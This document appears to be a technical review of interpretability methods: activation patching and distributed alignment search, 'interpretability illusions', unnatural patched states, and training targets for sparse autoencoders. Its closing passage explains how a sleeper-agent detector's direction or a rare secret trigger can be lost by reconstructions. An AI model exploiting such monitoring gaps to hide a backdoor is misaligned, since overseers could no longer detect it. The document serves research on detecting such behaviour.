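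Patching along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0.5, −0.5) and an output of −0.5. These two effects cancel when a researcher patches the whole state, but not when they patch along only one of the directions.

It is harder to diagnose a patch in the tiny network of Makelov and colleagues, which has the hidden state (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third coordinate, which normally carries the signal, gives (1, 0, 5), and patching the whole state gives (5, 0, 5). The output is 5 in all three cases, so we can't tell from the output alone which patch followed the network's normal route.

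### Experiments on names and facts

To look for the same effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then say that John gave something to someone, stopping before the recipient's name. The model usually predicts "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) that signal whether the repeated name was the first or second of the two, and heads in later layers that use this signal to predict the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

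They looked for the signal with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as hypothesized. They trained one direction on the hidden units of that MLP block and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. These sentences used names, objects, places and a sentence pattern that did not appear in training.

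The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. The researchers could therefore split the learned direction into a part inside the null space and a part in the *row space*, which contains everything perpendicular to the null space. The residual stream had no direction that all later attention heads ignored, so they instead used the directions that three of the signal-reading heads ignore when forming their queries.

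The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. At 100%, the two names had equal logits on average. The numbers in brackets show how many predictions switched to the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
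| Its row-space part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its null-space part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. The null-space part also distinguished the two name orders much better than the row-space part did. This matches the (a, b) example only approximately, because the row-space part still had some effect.

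In the residual stream, the row-space part of the learned direction kept most of the effect. Only the heads known to produce the signal, out of all the heads and MLP blocks, wrote different amounts along this direction for the two name orders. The training method therefore found a credible direction here, although it had found a misleading one elsewhere.

A direction trained on a randomly initialised MLP in the same position had an even larger effect, which suggests that the misleading direction depends little on what the MLP has learned. Using 100 directions instead of one didn't solve the problem. Patching them removed 62% of the logit difference, but patching their null-space and row-space parts as separate directions removed only 17%. In the residual stream, separating the parts made little difference (190% and 200%).

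Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP blocks between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The hidden units receive the signal, so some direction in the output matrix's large null space will probably vary with it. The output matrix has full rank, so some other direction can write the signal back to the residual stream. Intervening along a direction halfway between the two can then change the network's output, even if the MLP normally plays no part in the task.

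Their second experiment used 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP block of GPT-2 XL. Patching along this direction often made the model give the other landmark's location. The effect disappeared when they patched only the direction's row-space part, and patching the whole MLP hardly changed the logits of the two answers.

They also connected this result to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention on a single direction closely matched ROME's edits, and removing the direction's null-space part eliminated almost all of the intervention's effect. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. An edit is meant to change the model, so it can acceptably use a dormant pathway. Its success therefore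 doesn't show where the model originally stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object to the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that real hidden states naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a good description of a network may include a null-space part. In their view, a patch that works through such a direction reveals something true about the network's geometry.

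They support this with the three-coordinate network. The third coordinate carries the signal, but its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so someone using this test would wrongly reject the coordinate.

But the calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, and patching along a direction requires a unit vector. With a unit vector, the output is 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test. This network has only one output, so every row-space part lies along (0, 2, 1), and patching along that line always has the full effect. The example therefore shows that the test can miss a misleading direction, not that it rejects a good one.

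Wu and colleagues also question using the logit difference to measure a patch's success. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, the patch has halved the logit difference without changing any prediction. In the MLP experiment, 4.2% of predictions switched, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. However, GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of it would lower the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change.

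Their own experiments also show why a component may still be important when intervening on it switches few predictions, so a low switch rate is only weak evidence against it. Head 6 in layer 8 is one of the heads that produce the name-order signal, but a direction trained on that head alone switched 0% of predictions. A direction trained on all the heads switched many more. When several components contribute to an answer, each can matter even if changing it alone doesn't reverse the prediction.

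Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may not work for any other facts, and the experiment tests only the trivial hypothesis that the model will return the other input's answer. It shows that one can force a misleading result, but it provides little evidence about careful uses of DAS. This objection does not apply to the name experiment, which used new examples for testing.

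There is also another way to describe what happens in the MLP. It might contain two directions that both affect the choice of name but normally cancel. Grant and colleagues give an example of cancellation with the output

y = h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2,

where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every real input. Patching only h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1). The output falls from 1 to −1, exactly the source's output, although h₃ and h₄ normally determine the answer.

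Makelov and colleagues admit that this description is possible. They show that rotating the three-coordinate network gives the misleading direction the role the third coordinate had before. They consider cancellation unlikely in GPT-2 because a random MLP contains similar directions, and it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task.

The two groups agree on most of the observations. Wu and colleagues found that patching the residual stream switched about 70% of predictions and patching the MLP direction switched 4%, close to the original results. They also concluded that the MLP contains hardly any information about name order. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a successful patch means. The MLP direction is a real finding about what the model can be made to do, but patching the whole MLP gives better evidence of how the model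 normally chooses the name, and it suggests that this block plays little part in the choice.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how patching one direction can do more than patching the whole state. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target states, and let w be the gradient of the output. For small changes, patching along a unit direction d changes the output by

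(w·d)(d·Δ).

Added up over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects equal w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest possible effect is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖),

along the direction halfway between w and Δ. In the (a, b) example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so the whole state has no effect and the best direction has an effect of 0.5. If later layers read a + b instead, then w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state now changes the output by 1, but the best direction changes it by 1.21. So the excess can also appear when the network does use the information.

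They tested DAS in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the final hidden state, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the input. DAS with its usual objective exceeded this effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where their search had found a direction that could exceed it. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained directions from the same starting points to match the effect of switching the input, the directions' effects were typically within 3% of it. The excess therefore came mainly from the usual objective, which rewards larger effects.

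They also compared the two kinds of patch at 18,221 places inside six smaller models, each place being one part of the sentence at one layer. Patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, patching the DAS direction had a significant positive effect but patching the whole state did not, even in combination with another part of the sentence. These effects were usually small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the input, though a tenth were larger than 43%.

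In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B read the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At the word "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole state had 9% of the effect of switching the input, while patching only the DAS direction had 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention patterns at their unpatched values, the DAS effect also fell to 9%. The direction worked mainly by making later tokens attend more to "cherished", which patching the whole state did not do.

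Comparing a direction's effect with the whole state's shows how much of the effect the network produces through that place, but it can't confirm that the direction is the right one. In the three-coordinate network, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole state. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), although the other evidence supports that direction.

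The row-space test and the comparison with a full patch both detect the misleading direction in the (a, b) example and in GPT-2's MLP, but neither detects it in the three-coordinate network. Detecting it there requires looking at the patched states. Patching the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5), which differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output. Patching along the misleading direction gives (3, 2, 1), but the second coordinate is always 0 on real inputs.

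### Hidden states that no input produces

Grant and colleagues study how often interventions produce such unnatural states and when those states matter. They begin with a geometric argument. If a class's hidden states fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that the only convex sets that always contain the results of such swaps are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

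They then checked whether mean-difference patching, SAE reconstructions and a version of DAS cause this problem in language models. All three produced states that differed more from natural ones than two comparable sets of natural states differed from each other. This doesn't invalidate the methods, because the difference may not affect what the researcher wants to know.

A departure from the activations that real inputs produce is harmless to a claim about the model's output if it lies in the behavioural null space, meaning that it doesn't change the output. For example, suppose later layers use a coordinate a and only the sign of another coordinate b. If real inputs produce (1, 0.2) and (5, 0.9), patching b from the first into the second gives (5, 0.2). Perhaps no real input produces this combination, but the output doesn't change because b is still positive.

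The same departure can still undermine a claim about an individual weight. If a layer computes h₁ − h₂, raising both coordinates by 1 changes what each coordinate contributes but leaves the result the same, so a claim about the layer's output is unaffected. A researcher may also deliberately move a state within a supposed null space to test whether the output stays the same.

Departures become harmful when they activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three units:

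- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network predicts class A if the sum of the units is positive. Inputs from class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs from class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The network detects the first class A state through u₁ and the second through u₂, while u₃ is always 0.

The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes u₃ equal to 0.5 and leaves the other units at 0. The network's prediction switches to class A, but through a unit that the network never uses to recognise class A. Adding the same vector to the other class B state activates u₁, so in that case the intervention uses a normal pathway. A count of successful switches would not distinguish the two cases.

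Moving the first patched state to the nearest mixture of class A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All the units are then 0, and the network no longer chooses class A. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the natural range. But no input in the example produces this mixture either, so the correction doesn't restore a natural state.

An intervention can also look safe in the contexts a researcher tests but change the output unexpectedly in others. In an extension of the example, a third class, C, becomes more likely as a context value rises. On natural inputs, the network chooses C only if this value is above 1.25. The patch that activates u₃ lowers that threshold to 0.75. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would see the expected switch to class A and miss the lower threshold for C.

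### Keeping patched states closer to natural ones

To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective of DAS. If a patch should produce a state with certain values of the variables in the hypothesis, they average natural hidden states that have those values. The result is a target, h_CL, and the *counterfactual latent loss* compares the patched state ĥ with it:

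L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

They multiply this term by a chosen weight and add it to the usual DAS loss. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the interventions.

They also tested a version of the loss that compares only the components that are relevant under the hypothesis. They used it without the usual DAS loss, on artificial hidden states with two relevant features, 16 noise dimensions and ten classes. The new loss reduced the distance between patched and natural states along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007, with similar accuracy (99.7% with the usual loss and 99.9% with the new one). It also worked better when they transferred the learned directions to a different set of classes. Runs with larger distances in training tended to have lower accuracy after the transfer.

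These results are encouraging, but the transfer experiment used only small artificial tasks, and a smaller departure isn't necessarily safer. In the (a, b) example, the patched state (0.5, 0.5) is only 0.5 away from the line between the two natural states, yet the whole change in output comes through the dormant coordinate. The loss leaves less opportunity for such effects but doesn't test for them.

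Grant and colleagues propose a more direct test for claims about overall behaviour. They estimate the local shape of the natural states near a patched state, isolate the part of the patched state that departs from that shape, and add this part to many other natural states. If the output hardly changes for any of them, they classify the part as harmless. The result still depends on which states and contexts the researcher includes.

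### When an ablation hides a direction that matters

Hidden pathways can also cause the opposite mistake of dismissing something that the model normally relies on, because a backup hides the effect of ablating it. McGrath and colleagues described this in large language models in 2023 and called it the *Hydra effect*. Makelov and colleagues note that GPT-2 Small has backup attention heads for the name task.

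Suppose one component adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a backup adds 70% of any shortfall from that 2. Normally there is no shortfall, so the backup adds 0. If a researcher removes the main component, the backup adds 1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6. If the backup replaced the whole shortfall, the logit wouldn't fall at all. In both cases, the main component adds 2 when nothing is removed.

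To measure that contribution, the researcher can remove the main component while holding the backup at its normal value of 0. The logit then falls by the full amount, from 2 to 0. Freezing attention to find out how a learned direction gets its effect follows the same idea. Removing both components also lowers the logit to 0, but it requires knowing where the backup is.

Normalisation can partly compensate for an ablation even when no backup component takes over. Suppose the final hidden state is (4, 3), the output layer applies RMSNorm and reads the first coordinate, and two components each contribute 2 to that coordinate. Removing one component gives (2, 3). This halves the first coordinate, but it also shortens the state, so RMSNorm divides by a smaller number. The logit therefore falls by only 31%, from 1.13 to 0.78.

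### How flexible should the map be?

Patching along a direction is one way to match a hidden state with the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. A researcher can also use a nonlinear map to convert the state into those variables, change one of them, and convert the result back. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that using nonlinear maps can make the method uninformative because, as Grant and colleagues summarise the argument, a sufficiently powerful map can align any algorithm with a network under certain assumptions.

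The film-review network shows how this can happen. Suppose the sentiment h₁ and the language h₂ are each always +1 or −1, and the output ignores h₂. One hypothesis is that the network computes r = h₁h₂ and then multiplies r by h₂ to recover h₁. The map from (h₁, h₂) to (h₁h₂, h₂) is invertible on the four possible states, so we can test this hypothesis by patching.

For a favourable English review, (1, 1), r and h₂ are both 1. Patching the language variable from a French review keeps r at 1 and sets h₂ to −1. Converting back gives h₁ = r × h₂ = −1, so the network predicts "negative", which matches the proposed algorithm. Every other swap also matches. The language seems to control the prediction only because the map changes the sentiment whenever the researcher changes the language.

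Allowing only linear maps rules out this map, but it doesn't remove the problem. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. In the film-review network, a favourable French review has the state (1, −1) and a favourable English one has the state (1, 1). Patching along (1, 1)/√2 from the French review into the English one gives (0, 0). The probability of "positive" falls from 88% to 50%, although the reviews differ only in language. Patching the whole state leaves the probability at 88%.

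## Should a reconstruction copy the hidden state or preserve its effect?

Grant and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions differ measurably from natural hidden states. Some error is unavoidable because an SAE describes each hidden state with only a few learned directions, but researchers can choose which errors to avoid. They usually train the SAE to copy the hidden state as closely as possible. They can also train it to preserve the model's output, which lets it leave out directions that later layers ignore.

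### What squared error rewards

An SAE has a *dictionary* of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many more than the hidden state has dimensions. It computes a coefficient for each direction and adds up the directions in those amounts:

c = ReLU(Wh + b),  ĥ = b′ + Σⱼ cⱼdⱼ.

The standard training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ cⱼ.

The first term is the squared error of the copy ĥ. The second pushes most coefficients to zero, which is meant to make each remaining direction stand for one concept. Some SAEs instead keep only the k largest coefficients.

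The squared-error loss does not depend on the later layers. Suppose the dictionary leaves out a direction v and replaces the component along it with its average, m. The error is then (v·h − m)v, and its average squared length is the variance of the component. Squared error therefore favours directions along which hidden states vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them.

To preserve the output, the SAE should instead keep the change in the prediction small. For a small error e, the formula from Shafran and Geva puts this change at about half the average of eᵀGe, where G describes the output's sensitivity. Leaving out v then costs half its variance times its sensitivity, vᵀGv, as long as the two are unrelated across contexts. The two costs can rank directions in opposite orders:

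| Direction | Variance | Sensitivity | Squared error if left out | KL divergence if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The squared error along the first direction is 100 times as large as the squared error along the second, but it affects the output only a tenth as much. Removing 2% of the squared error along the first direction would lower the training loss more than removing all of it along the second, but would reduce the KL divergence by only 0.001.

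The same thing could happen in the film-review network if the language coordinate were +2 or −2 instead of +1 or −1. An SAE with room for one direction would keep the language and drop the sentiment, and the network would then give every review a 50% chance of being positive.

The formula holds only for small errors, and an error of 10, the standard deviation of the first direction, may be too large. Researchers who train on the output therefore usually run the rest of the network and measure the actual change in its output. They also have to choose the measure carefully, because the squared distance between logits can be a poor guide to changes in the prediction, as Xu showed.

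### Are reconstruction errors unusually harmful?

The size of an error only weakly predicts its effect. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the hidden states of language models and found only a weak correlation between the length of a change and its effect on the loss. The effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the change. The gradient of the loss generally gave a more accurate estimate of the effect than length did, especially for small changes and in later layers.

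The squared dot product of this gradient with v, (∇L·v)², averages to exactly vᵀGv when the next token is sampled from the model's own predictions.

In 2024, Gurnee described SAE errors in GPT-2 Small as "pathological", reporting that they changed the predictions much more than random errors of the same length. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison with random errors that matched this variation, and most of the difference in effect disappeared. In layer 6 it nearly vanished, though the results differed between layers.

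Their result also shows that in GPT-2, unlike in the two-direction example, directions with more variance tend to matter more. In the example, errors that match the variation of real hidden states would lie mostly along the first direction and disturb the output less than errors spread evenly over both. In GPT-2, they disturbed it more. Squared error is therefore a reasonable rough guide to importance in that model, but there are exceptions.

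### Training on the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the output directly. They put the reconstruction into GPT-2 Small in place of the hidden state, ran the remaining layers, and penalised the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones. GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed. A second version of these *end-to-end* SAEs also penalised differences in the hidden states of later layers:

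KL + sparsity penalty + (β/n) Σₖ ‖ĥₖ − hₖ‖²,

where the sum runs over the later layers, β/n sets its weight, and ĥₖ is the hidden state that layer k produces from the reconstruction.

The table compares three SAEs in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that raised the model's loss by similar amounts. The model's normal loss on the same text was 3.139.

| Training target | Directions active per token | Directions in use overall | Increase in loss |
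|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later hidden states | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did with the same number of active directions. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but doubling the standard SAE's training data or enlarging its dictionary didn't noticeably narrow the gap in loss.

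Braun and colleagues also found a real direction with high variance and little effect. Before layer 10, hidden states varied most along a direction with extreme values at the first token of a text. When the researchers replaced the component along this direction at all other tokens with its value from another text, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 highest-variance directions they tested.

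The standard SAE nevertheless reproduced this component accurately. In a plot that grouped similar dictionary directions, a cluster pointing away from the component contained 593 directions from the standard SAE and only 2 from the second end-to-end version. The end-to-end SAE reproduced the component almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). Keeping it at the first token makes sense if GPT-2 uses extreme values there to attract surplus attention, as Cancedda found in LLaMA-2.

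### The same output by another route

An SAE can preserve the output without preserving the computation that normally produces it. When Braun and colleagues trained only on the output, the hidden states in every later layer differed much more from the originals than with a standard SAE. In layer 6, excluding the first token, the reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original hidden states, compared with 92% for the standard SAE. LayerNorm largely compensates for the shorter length in the next block's input, but the outputs of later blocks then make up more of the residual stream than usual.

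Preserving the output also doesn't determine which directions an SAE learns. Two runs with different random seeds both preserved the output but learned quite different directions. Braun and colleagues found standard SAEs more consistent, but that may depend on the SAE's design. The research group EleutherAI trained pairs of standard SAEs that keep the k largest coefficients, using the same data in the same order, and found that only about 53% of the directions matched.

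Penalising differences in later layers brought the hidden states much closer to their normal path and made the directions more consistent between seeds. But the penalty can also preserve unused information, because skip connections carry an ignored direction forward, so dropping it changes the later hidden states too. The second version could discard the unused component in layer 10, perhaps partly because Braun and colleagues gave the penalty a small weight there (β = 0.05, compared with 2.5 in layers 2 and 6).

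Lee and Heimersheim found another sign that end-to-end SAEs rely on the output being insensitive to some large changes in the hidden state. They took the error of each reconstruction and moved the hidden state further in that direction. With end-to-end SAEs, the predictions changed little until the distance passed about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real hidden states in that layer are about 82 apart on average. The reconstructions may therefore lie far from the original but still on its activation plateau. If so, a researcher who starts steering from the reconstruction might leave the plateau sooner than one who starts from the original.

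Adding a direction from the dictionary trained only on the output changed the predictions less than adding one from a standard dictionary. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that this training spreads the directions too evenly over the space, including parts where real hidden states vary little. A dictionary can therefore reproduce a hidden state's effect well even if its individual directions are poor steering vectors.

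### Cheaper ways to take the output into account

Most of the benefit may not require full end-to-end training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on squared error and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This reduced the extra loss caused by reconstruction by 20% to 50%. In Gemma-2-2B, this method matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time with 40, 80 or 160 active directions per token, but did worse with 20.

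Much of the harm from standard training seems to come from a simple error. Karvonen got more than half the improvement with a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights. Several other small corrections, including changes to the language model itself, also helped, but combining them added little.

Lower loss didn't consistently make the dictionaries more useful. Karvonen tested them on SAEBench, a set of benchmarks that checks, for example, whether single directions identify concepts and whether changing one fact about a city leaves others intact. The short end-to-end finetuning improved some scores and lowered others, depending on the type of SAE. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on several tests, though they preserved the output about as well. Karvonen suggests that this may be because they trained on neighbouring tokens of the same text, since end-to-end training can't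 shuffle hidden states from many texts together. But they may also represent the model's computation more faithfully in ways that these benchmarks don't measure.

Olmo and colleagues kept squared error as the training loss and used gradients only to choose which directions should be active. Their SAE keeps the k directions with the highest scores

cⱼ(1 + β|dⱼ·∇L|),

so a direction with a small coefficient can still be active if it strongly affects the loss. In GPT-2 Small, this lowered the added loss slightly for a given number of active directions. The effect on steering was much larger. Adding one of the directions raised the probability of the tokens most closely associated with it over five times as much, on average, as with an ordinary SAE. The strongest directions were similar in both, but the gradient-based dictionary had fewer that did almost nothing.

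When this method is used to explain a prediction, its choice of active directions can reflect information the model didn't have at the time, because computing the loss requires the token that actually comes next.

Another approach is to remove insensitive directions from the hidden states before training the SAE. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B to the final hidden state, including effects on later tokens. They kept the 1,536 directions that this average Jacobian amplified most and discarded the other 768. The hidden states did better on SAEBench with those 768 directions removed. When they trained a new type of SAE, though, removing them helped only slightly, and only in tests limited to very few features.

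Noroozi and colleagues warn that the discarded directions aren't a null space and may matter in some contexts. Averaging the Jacobian makes it more likely that a discarded direction matters, because opposite effects cancel. If a movement raises a number in the final hidden state by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the number in every context. Averaging G avoids this cancellation because vᵀGv is never negative.

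### Decomposing effects instead of hidden states

*Contribution decomposition* (CODEC) changes what the SAE rebuilds. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, first calculate how much each hidden unit contributes to an output y. The simplest version multiplies the unit's value by its gradient:

contributionⱼ = hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ.

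They then train an SAE on these contributions to find groups of units that tend to act together.

A unit contributes only if it is active and the output responds to it. For a favourable English review with the hidden state (1, 1), the contributions to the "positive" logit are (1, 0). A French review with the state (1, −1) has the same contributions, so an SAE trained on these contributions can't learn to distinguish the two languages. In the three-coordinate network of Makelov and colleagues, the contributions are (0, 0, x), so neither the disconnected coordinate nor the dormant one contributes.

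Melander and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the logit of the most likely class as y. Instead of using a single gradient, they averaged gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, so that the contributions add up to the change in the output. The groups from contributions matched individual classes better than the groups from activations did, especially in the middle layers. Removing the channels that a contribution group weighted most heavily also reduced accuracy on its class more selectively. For example, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but hardly affected other classes.

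In a vision transformer, groups of activations correlated more strongly with the classes than groups of contributions did. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels in an activation group hurt other classes more than the intended one. Removing contribution groups was more selective, though less so than in ResNet-50.

The method depends on which output the researcher chooses. If that output is the top logit, a unit that raises every logit equally counts as contributing, even though it changes no probability. Models of the retina have no single logit that represents the answer, so Melander and colleagues measured how unexpected the output cells' combined response was. They have timed the calculation of contributions in a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, but they haven't trained a dictionary on one.

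A list of contributions can't replace the hidden state either. When a unit's gradient is zero, its contribution is zero whatever its value, so nobody can recover the value from the contribution.

### What an output-based target can lose

A direction in the hidden state that one output ignores can be important for another, as a study of neutrino detection shows. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) analyses PolarBERT, a transformer that reads light pulses from a detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in a hidden state of 256 numbers, from which an output network, or *head*, estimates the direction the neutrino came from.

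They trained a standard SAE on these hidden states. Replacing a hidden state with its reconstruction changed the estimated direction by only 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when they replaced it with the average state. One dictionary direction identified bright events with little noise at an AUROC of 0.91, and still reached 0.79 after they matched the events on properties such as total light and number of pulses.

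The head hardly used this information. Removing the dictionary direction for bright, clean events raised the estimate's error by 0.03°, about as much as removing unrelated directions. Removing all 194 directions that became less active as noise increased also had no meaningful effect, nor did writing values from clean events into noisy ones.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained four more dictionaries to preserve the head's output. Two used only that target, and neither had a direction that identified bright, clean events (the best AUROC was 0.53). They had 16 and 11 directions that affected the estimate, but none matched any physical concept the researchers tested. The other two also penalised squared error, and both recovered a direction for bright, clean events (AUROC about 0.87), but removing it still didn't affect the estimate.

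The researchers trained a second head on the same hidden states to predict the first head's error, and it used information that the first head ignored. Removing the original SAE's direction for bright, clean events raised the predicted error by roughly 36%. The second head's predictions also helped identify accurate estimates. The median error in the estimated direction was 51.3° across all events, 20.2° among the fifth with the most light, and 3.2° among the fifth with the lowest predicted error. The dictionaries trained purely on the first head's output had no direction for a concept that the second head relied on.

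The same risk applies to monitoring, because a detector like the one for sleeper agents may read an unused direction, and a reconstruction that preserves only the output need not keep that direction. Nielsen and colleagues trained student models to match a teacher's probabilities, and those models lost attributes in a similar way.

A reconstruction is more likely to keep information that later tokens need if the training target includes the predictions for those tokens. Braun and colleagues replaced the hidden states throughout a text and compared all the predictions, so dropping information that helped later in the same text raised the training loss. A target that compared only predictions for the next token would not penalise that omission, and even Braun and colleagues' target couldn't cover effects beyond the 1,024 tokens of each training text.

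Both targets can miss directions that matter only on rare inputs. If a secret trigger appears once in a million tokens, and dropping the direction that detects it changes the prediction by 5 nats each time, the average change is only 0.000005 nats. Copying the hidden state doesn't solve this. If the trigger moves the hidden state by 10 along that direction and other inputs don't move it at all, the direction's variance is only about 0.0001.

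A faithful copy also isn't evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs for trained Pythia models with SAEs for the same models with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar scores for reconstruction and for how well another model could explain their directions.
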